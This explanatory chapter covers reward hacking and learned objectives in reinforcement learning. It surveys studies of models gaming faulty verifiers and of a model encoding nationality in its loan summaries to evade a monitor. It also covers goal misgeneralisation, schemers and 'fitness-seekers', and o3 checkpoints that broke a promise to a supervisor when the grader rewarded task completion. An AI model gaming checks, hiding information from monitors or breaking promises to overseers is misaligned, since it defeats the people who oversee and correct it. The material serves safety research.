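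Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found the same division. In one study, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72 per cent on MATH-500, against 76 per cent without the errors. In another, the verifier wrongly passed answers that contained the trigger "python", and the share of right answers ended at 0.6 per cent instead of 85.6 per cent. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because using it added too little reward. Tolerance of random errors also varies between models. A Llama model collapsed when the experimenters reversed 30 per cent of the rewards.

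### When wrong answers pass

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a trick of this kind in a puzzle about trains. The model reads descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to write a logical rule that separates the two groups. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east. But the verifier tests only whether the answer gives each train the right label, so "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" also passes, although it contains no rule.

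To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties, and tested the model's original answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. On 1,000 puzzles of increasing difficulty, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed with the old names and failed with the new ones. GPT-5 gave 4. GPT-5 mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting but more than 80 at its highest, mostly on the hardest puzzles.

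Models that had apparently not been trained with verifiable rewards gave no such answers. This comparison is limited evidence, because Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models trained this way gave no such answers either. Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with the renaming check. With the original verifier, the two scores separated at around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by the end. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

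Renaming closes this loophole, but a model could still list the eastbound trains by the colours and lengths of their cars. That answer would pass after the renaming as long as no westbound train matched any of the descriptions, but it would be no closer to a general rule than a list of names.

Ordinary test suites accept some incorrect programs, even when nobody has planted false passes in them. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and the extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred more. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these problems, rewarding it with the original tests in one set of runs and with the extra tests in the other. Everything else was the same, with five random seeds per set and 400 training steps per run. Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the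 data.

The model trained on the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward, as expected, because those tests were easier to pass. On new problems scored with the extra tests, it finished only 0.2 points behind the other model. The upper limit of the estimate for this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. The result held for two other small models.

Zhang could also predict where the false passes would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang recorded what fraction of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This fraction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. On the problems that this measure flagged, 46 per cent of the rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2 per cent on the others.

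Zhang calls the remaining findings exploratory. A review of all 2,821 false passes in the first model's runs found that only about 48 per cent of the programs were wrong. In most other cases, the extra tests had rejected acceptable code, used invalid inputs or required some convention. The share of false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes.

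*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts of such results. In one, training tolerates false passes, and any reward hacking comes from the starting model. In the other, training amplifies reward hacking. The two experiments suggest that each account fits a different kind of error. On the train puzzles, one trick works on every problem, so what a model learns from it on one puzzle helps on all the others. The faulty Python programs had little in common. On the problem with the most persistent false passes, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. But Zhang's models were small and trained briefly, and larger models might find something to exploit in the same tests.

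### Why the training record cannot reveal the problem

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward rises while correctness falls. They assume that the verifier never rejects a right answer. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that pass and $q$ the share of passing attempts that are wrong, so the share of right answers is $p(1-q)$. As training changes $p$ and $q$ over time, this share changes at the rate

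$$(1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt} \;-\; p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The first term is the gain from passing more often, and the second is the loss as wrong answers make up a larger share of the passes. Correctness falls whenever the loss is larger than the gain.

This can happen in the example with the trick. Suppose 80 per cent of attempts use the trick, 10 per cent give the right answer and the verifier rejects the other 10 per cent. A small update that raises the pass rate by 1 point increases use of the trick by 1.3 points and reduces right answers by 0.3 points. As in the earlier tie, the trick's lead grows because the learner tries it more often.

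Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from the training record alone whether the verifier is passing wrong answers. The same verifier could give the same rewards in two situations, one where every answer it passes is right and one where some are wrong. Training would then produce the same answers, scores and changes to the model in both, so a monitor that uses only this record must raise the alarm equally often in both. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer false passes without also reducing right answers.

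Despite this result, a person who knows the subject can read an answer and see that it is wrong. Moya and colleagues call this judgement an *audit*, and they audit some of the passing answers to correct the training. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this trend.

### When right answers fail

Making tests stricter to prevent false passes can also make them reject good solutions. The clearest evidence comes from two benchmarks for coding models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was repaired. The model's change must pass tests that failed before the original repair and passed after it, as well as tests that check that the rest of the program still works. The model doesn't see these tests.

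For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | Rejects working solutions written differently |
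| Tests check functions the description leaves out | 18.8% | Rejects solutions that do everything asked |
| Other faults | 5.1% | Various |

In the first group, one problem is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The original programmer wrote a new function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, but the description never mentions the name. A correct solution that uses a different name fails before the tests check the diagrams. In the second group, one problem comes from a repair that fixed three faults in the same mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so they may be reasonable for the original repair and still be wrong for this task.

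The figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for a strong model, and faulty tests can make a problem difficult. OpenAI found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16 per cent of the full 500.

OpenAI's second complaint is contamination. The projects are public, and every model it examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. This makes narrow tests even more misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. If a designer used these tests as a reward, training would reinforce remembering the original repair and would not reward an equally good new one.

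OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 as broken, and a separate review by engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

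Some of the tasks in that estimate can fail a sensible solution, because their tests require details the prompt doesn't specify or because the prompt leaves out requirements or misleads the model. Others let an incomplete solution pass because their tests cover too little. Engineers named inadequate coverage as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

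A benchmark's tests can be both too loose and too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which, for 28.5 per cent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong. When language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9 per cent of those tests were defective and rejected even the original repair.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

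All of these checks give an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result. Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, with popularising this approach in language models. An outcome check uses few resources, needs no human labels, and was considered hard to exploit. It also leaves the model free to find its own method, as AlphaGo was when it was rewarded for winning.

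An outcome check can reward a right answer that came from wrong reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 36/64 into 3/4, when the right answer is 9/16. Rewarding the first answer reinforces the method, and the model may then use it on the second problem. If the designer wants valid reasoning as well as the right number, the check should have failed the first answer.

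A *process reward* scores the individual steps. Uesato and colleagues proposed this for mathematical word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Scoring each step also gives the model feedback on where a long solution went wrong. In the fraction example, a process reward could penalise the crossing-out even though the answer is right.

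Developers usually train a second model, called a process reward model, to judge the steps. Gupta and Joshi report several weaknesses in these models. In one study, 43 per cent of the reward gained through training disappeared when the researchers rephrased the responses, which suggests that the process reward model had rewarded the wording. In another, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 71 to 31 per cent when the researchers used such a model to score whole answers. Training a model against a check on its visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to disguise whatever the check penalises.

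### MONA: judging each step by what it should lead to

Even when each step is scored, ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with the rewards that follow it. The model can therefore learn to take steps that make later scores easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a task in which a model writes tests from a description and then writes code that has to pass them. A judge scores the tests for correctness but not for how much they cover.

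Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9 from the judge. The model's code then passes half of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones:

| First step | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Trivial tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because of the second reward. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", ignores that reward when it updates the first step. Each step is reinforced only by its own immediate reward and a judge's approval, which estimates how useful the step will be later:

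$$\text{ordinary training: } r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \cdots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + \text{approval}_t$$

In the table, thorough and trivial tests now tie at 0.9. MONA removes the model's incentive to abandon thorough tests, though it adds no incentive to write them. This was enough in the experiment, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash and ten seeds per method. The ordinarily trained model earned more measured reward, but the MONA model did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

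In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and its decisions followed the tone, but the monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to its results.

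MONA resembles shaping with a good potential, since both let a learner choose well without looking far ahead. With potential-based shaping, later rewards eventually correct wrong guidance. MONA deliberately leaves those rewards out, because a model trained on them also learns to exploit them. As a result, the model keeps doing whatever the judge mistakenly approves.

In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and rewarded the summary according to the result. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. The approval must therefore be a prediction, made before the result is known.

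MONA performs worse when the best plan is one the judge can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have difficulty finding AlphaGo's 37th move. It also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that checks for each test input and prints the expected output. The designer has to make the steps short enough to judge well, but shorter steps make the model depend on the judge for more of its planning. A compromise is to let the model learn from rewards a few steps ahead. In a small grid experiment with a deliberately unreliable judge, a robot needed some of this lookahead to do its task, but with too much, it learned to block a camera and score twice.

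In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They preferred better monitoring while developers could still notice and fix reward hacking, and saw MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

### An experiment with an exact check on the reasons

In most experiments on process rewards, nobody knows the true quality of each step. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task where a program can compute it. An access policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The model must state the decision and cite the features behind it. There are only 124,416 cases, so a program can check them all and find every smallest set of features that determines a decision.

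The exact reward combines *precision*, the share of cited features that matter, with *recall*, the share of the necessary features that the model cites. It uses their F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, with penalties for wrong decisions and excessive length. Suppose three particular features settle a case. An explanation that cites them along with five irrelevant ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/8:

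| Explanation, with the right decision | Exact reward | Decision only | Recall only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the three features | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds five irrelevant features | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites only irrelevant features | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven faulty versions of the check and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each for 150 steps, while the exact check scored every response without affecting the training. One faulty version, the *sufficiency* check, tests whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so it also gives full marks to the padded explanation. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on policies it had not seen. Where the table gives two results, they come from different seeds:

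| Check used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact check (control) | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.714 |
| Random errors in reading citations, 5% | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% | 0.641 |
| Outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell some features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
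| Language model reads the citations | 0.865 |

The model learned to pad when trained with either of the two checks that ignored padding. By the end of one run, it scored 0.940 on the sufficiency check, while its true score was 0.667. The decision-only check failed because the model nearly always got the decision right from the start, so all its attempts in a group usually earned the same reward. As a result, it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

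Checking reasons was not automatically better than checking decisions, since both checks that rewarded padding ended below the decision-only check. Random errors of 15 per cent or more did about as much damage as padding, but the low scores from the noisy checks would have given a designer some warning. The outdated policy's scores were also too low, but this did no harm because they still ranked explanations in nearly the right order.

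Arunkumar and colleagues measured this ranking before training by writing explanations of known quality and counting how often each check scored the worse of two higher, with a tie counting as half. The decision-only check did so 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and the sufficiency check 21 per cent. This *selection error*, together with whether the check scored too high or too low on average, predicted which kind of failure would follow.

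Ten further runs with different software and settings, including a second model, support the direction of the result more than its size. The sufficiency check lowered the true score relative to the control in all ten, clearly in seven, but the drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original run. Several possible explanations did not account for the difference. The task is unusually narrow, and the language-model judge was tested in only one run, so its good result doesn't show that such judges are generally safe.

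### Choosing a check

The choice depends on whether the designer cares only about the result, and on whether the model can influence how a later step is scored. For some common tasks, it might look like this:

| Task | A reasonable check | A mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a number | Compare answers, allowing equivalent forms | Accepts 0.5 but rejects 1/2 |
| Repair a program | Test its behaviour on many inputs | Requires a name the prompt doesn't mention |
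| Find a general rule | Apply the rule to renamed and new cases | Accepts a list of the examples |
| Explain a decision | Check the reasons and penalise irrelevant ones | Rewards citing everything |
| Write tests, then code | Judge the tests without using the code's later score | Accepts correct tests that cover too little |

Even an apparently exact check needs testing. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem the designer intended.

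Before training, the designer can collect attempts from the starting model on each type of problem and read some that pass and some that fail. A good solution that fails shows that the check is too narrow. The designer can also use *fuzzing*, which *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies to verifiers, to search for responses that pass when they shouldn't. This can find faults such as a check that treats a program's printed output as evidence that the program works.

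Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that if the check has to err, it should score too low rather than too high. That seems sensible as long as the check still accepts every kind of good solution. Rejecting right answers at random wastes some training, but a check that accepts only one method teaches the model to use that method.

The designer also needs to keep reading answers during training, since the model may find a trick the starting model never tried. If 10 per cent of passing answers are wrong, a random sample of 30 passing answers has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one wrong answer. If 1 per cent are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 320. It makes sense to read more answers from the hardest problems, where right answers are rare and wrong answers that pass make up a larger share of what training reinforces.

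## Finding out what objective the trained system has learned

Even a perfect verifier can score only what a system does in training. The system's *learned objective*, the goal its behaviour is directed at, may differ from the intended one but earn the same scores. The difference appears only when conditions change, and by then people may already rely on the system.

### A coin that was always at the end

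The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents handle levels they haven't seen. The player starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The agent received only the pixels on the screen and became good at reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

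The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was what the designers wanted it to do. But in training, going to the coin and going to the right were the same behaviour, so they earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Unlike a system that hacks its reward, the CoinRun agent scored badly on its training reward when the researchers moved the coin.

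In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin was placed at random, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50 per cent. Many coins lie on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can pick them up without aiming for them. The replication suggests that the extra 3.63 percentage points may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

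### How much variety it took

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in only 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) kept the coin near the end but let it appear anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level. The resulting agent could also find coins in the rest of the level.

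If an agent that always runs right collects 55.5 per cent of the randomly placed coins, it misses a coin in about 0.9 per cent of all the training levels. That small loss of reward was apparently enough to favour pursuing the coin, because in the 98 per cent of levels without randomly placed coins, the two objectives earned the same reward and nothing favoured running right.

Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in progressively larger areas around the corner, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. So a designer can't assume that a few unusual examples will be enough.

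In a different maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had never required it to tell colour from shape, so the reward doesn't determine which choice is correct. That depends on whether the designer intended the agent to seek yellow things or lines.

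An agent can also learn to pursue something that was useful in training but not itself rewarded. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, although half were useless. This agent's reward was correct, unlike the faulty reward given to the program that stayed at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge.

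### Several objectives in one system

The CoinRun agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose its actions and a *critic* that estimated the value of each situation. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic on 950 images and found that its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there, but this agent ran through all 114 times it reached the wall.

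The designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall. Anyone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall. "The objective" of a trained system may therefore be a simplification, and designers should say which part of the system or which behaviour they mean.

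Sometimes a system has no objective worth the name, because it has only memorised a sequence of moves. To tell the difference, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path. In one, an agent is heading for some particular square. In the other, a fixed rule reacts to whatever is in the next cell. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{p_{\text{agent}}(\text{path})}{p_{\text{agent}}(\text{path}) + p_{\text{rule}}(\text{path})}$$

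Langosco and colleagues tested this method on paths they constructed on a 20 by 20 grid. For paths that led straight to the goal's old position, the calculated probability that the path came from an agent was over 99.9 per cent. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, it was about 7 per cent. The method needs a list of possible goals, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

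### Why more watching may not help

Watching a trained system for longer may not settle what objective it has learned. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that some uncertainty about the reward remains even with unlimited data. They study programs that infer a reward from behaviour, but a person watching a trained system has the same problem.

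Suppose a robot can either squeeze past a vase or make a detour that costs two extra moves. In the training room, the vase breaks half the time when the robot squeezes past. Here are two rewards that the robot might be maximising:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the detour | −2 | −2 |
| Squeezes past and the vase survives | 0 | −10 |
| Squeezes past and the vase breaks | −10 | 0 |
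| Average for squeezing past in the training room | −5 | −5 |
| Average for squeezing past where the vase always breaks | −10 | 0 |

Reward A penalises breaking the vase, and reward B penalises leaving it whole. In the training room, the detour is the better choice under both rewards, so the robot leaves the vase whole. In a room where squeezing past always breaks the vase, reward A still favours the detour, but reward B favours breaking the vase.

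Skalse and colleagues call the difference between A and B a *redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Optimal behaviour is consistent with even more reward functions, because it would be the same if the penalty in reward A were 100 instead of 10, or if the designer added a potential-based bonus.

Imperfect behaviour reveals more about the reward than optimal behaviour does. Suppose the robot sometimes picks the worse option, with probabilities that follow the softmax rule. It squeezes past about 5 per cent of the time if the average return from doing so is 3 lower than from the detour, and 27 per cent of the time if it is 1 lower. An observer can therefore use these frequencies to work out the size of the penalty, but still can't tell A from B. Skalse and colleagues prove that behaviour of this kind determines the reward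 except for redistributions and potential-based bonuses.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that if an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment, then for any chosen value, some reward that fits all the old behaviour gives the action that value on average there. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the action's outcome as well as the action itself. It doesn't show which rewards are likely, and few people would expect ordinary training to produce a robot that dislikes intact vases. But in CoinRun, the natural guess that the agent was going for the coin was wrong. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the uncertainty, and in the vase example one visit to the second room is enough.

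### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

When a system's behaviour fits several objectives, it helps to know which ones training tends to produce. Researchers disagree about this, especially about whether a system will come to pursue the reward itself.

One view is that trained systems learn proxies for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger and colleagues (2019) with an early version of this view, in which a trained network runs its own optimisation process, with an *inner objective* that may differ from the outer one its designers set. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system can learn the wrong goal without such a process. They expect a system to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected people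 for having descendants but produced people who mostly care more about things like food and love.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against the assumption that a capable system will pursue reward for its own sake. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. The robot wasn't thinking about the button, so training doesn't strengthen thoughts about it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it. Turner adds that it may have a reason not to, because pressing the button would retrain the robot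 to care about something other than trash.

The arithmetic of policy-gradient learning supports part of this. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the reward multiplied the change to the learner's action scores. The calculation did not require the learner to represent reward, though it did not rule it out.

Turner responds to the common objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce systems that pursue reward. He replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, for example, training also favours agents that go to red objects. This answers the objection, but it also implies that if the grader's approval always accompanies reward, training favours pursuing approval as much as doing the task. Turner relies on timing to decide between these possibilities,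 because he expects a system to learn about trash well before it learns about reward.

Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Some other algorithms calculate the value of every state and then choose the actions with the highest values. With enough calculation, they end up going wherever the reward is, however far away. A program that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward also pursues reward by design. Turner replies that guarantees of this kind assume conditions, such as trying every action, that don't hold for real-world systems.

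His argument is harder to make for language models, and he wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effect of pretraining. A pretrained model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and test suites before reinforcement learning begins. If its early attempts score better when they include reasoning about what the grader will check, training will reinforce that reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that predicting the grader improves scores in many different tasks, which makes a model more likely to learn to rely on it.

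Reward hacking doesn't settle the dispute, because a model that skips difficult tests may have learned only the habit of skipping them. Højmark and colleagues therefore distinguish reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may behave impeccably as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

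### Fitness-seekers

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the debate has focused too narrowly on reward. It uses *fitness-seeker* for any system that pursues success in training and selection or something closely tied to it. The usual example is a system that pursues reward on the current episode. A system could also pursue the return credited to its current action. These two goals coincide when a language model receives one reward at the end of an episode, but they would differ under MONA, which gives separate approval for each step. A third kind, the *influence-seeker*, tries to get deployed even if that means giving up reward.

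Redwood considers these objectives plausible because each is a single goal that works in every training task. A *schemer*, which performs well only to gain power later, needs an extra step of reasoning to connect good performance with its real aim. Training never uses the part of a schemer that would abandon good performance if another strategy served that aim better, so that part may gradually disappear. Redwood also says that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise, and that training may instead produce a collection of narrower habits that together score well.

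The accounts make different predictions once the reward, the grader's approval and the intended task come apart. The table simplifies them, since a real system may have a mixture of objectives:

| Learned objective | The grader rewards something the user doesn't want | The system can get its reward without doing the task | Taking that reward would get the system withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended task | Follows the user | Does the task | Does the task |
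| A proxy, such as passing the visible tests | Passes the tests | Passes the tests | Passes the tests |
| Reward on the current episode | Follows the grader | Takes the reward | Takes the reward |
| Being deployed | Follows the grader if this helps it get deployed | Takes the reward if this helps it get deployed | Refuses the reward |

Turner expects something like the first two rows, while Redwood also takes the last two seriously. Redwood describes an *honest test* to tell the last two apart. Developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about current reward should accept, even if the developers then withdraw it, while an influence-seeker should refuse.

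However, the system may not believe the offer. If developers train it to refuse, they may only teach it to distrust such offers, or the training may favour an influence-seeker that would have refused anyway. Passing the test after such training is therefore very little evidence about the system's objective.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) predicts that fitness-seekers will do good work only where someone might check it. Redwood worries especially about AI safety research, which is hard to check and could look convincing without being sound. It acknowledges that the analysis is speculative and that poor work has other explanations. For example, a system may do badly on tasks that are hard to check because it never received useful feedback on them.

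### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model does what its grader rewards, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research based a test on this idea. They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. It could have done this to please either the user or whoever was running the test.

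Researchers trained models on made-up articles, memos and other documents that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never described how AI models respond, so a model couldn't learn the behaviour by copying it from them.

Changing only the model's belief about what the grader prefers was not enough to show which objective it had learned. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts to use them instead of loops. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. Models in early versions of the experiment did draw such conclusions about users.

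The final method therefore uses two copies of the model and sets the grader against someone else, such as the user. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their summary of the work, define the *grader gap* as

$$\text{rate}(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{user prefers the opposite}) - \text{rate}(\text{user prefers } f,\ \text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

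where each rate is how often the copy's code has the feature $f$. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 points towards the grader. A model that sides with users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of about zero. For averages over many tasks, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, because a rate that is already close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.

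Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose objective they had chosen themselves. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour is hard to interpret without a comparison model.

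A second check used models that Redwood had trained to reward hack. With comprehensions as the feature, the average grader gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the reward-hacking version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood judged that the Kimi model had taken on reward hacking less strongly, which fits the smaller change.

### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four saved versions, or *checkpoints*, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three features of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They also set the users, the leadership and the law against one another.

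The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. Those gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had simply become better at acting on any newly learned preference. The trend was clear on the short Python tasks but weaker and less certain on some others.

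Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finish a programming task that required it. The documents described a grader that rewarded either task completion or honesty, and an OpenAI leadership that preferred the other.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
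|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it learned anything from the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so the belief that the grader rewards completion made little difference. The belief that it rewards honesty nearly stopped the promise-breaking. In a second task, on falsifying reports, the late checkpoint's behaviour again depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent rate might think the model was fairly honest, even though its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

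These results apply to the tasks Højmark and colleagues tested and to checkpoints without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. The models didn't always recall the documents when working on a task, and some unnoticed feature of the documents may have favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the trend, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, but none adequately explained it. They also can't tell from this method whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it for some further purpose.

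The experiment also does not make the model choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward, which is the choice in Turner's definition. A model that breaks a promise to finish a program is still doing the programming task. The results are good evidence that a model's behaviour can come to depend on its beliefs about the grader, but much weaker evidence that it would give up the task to collect the reward.

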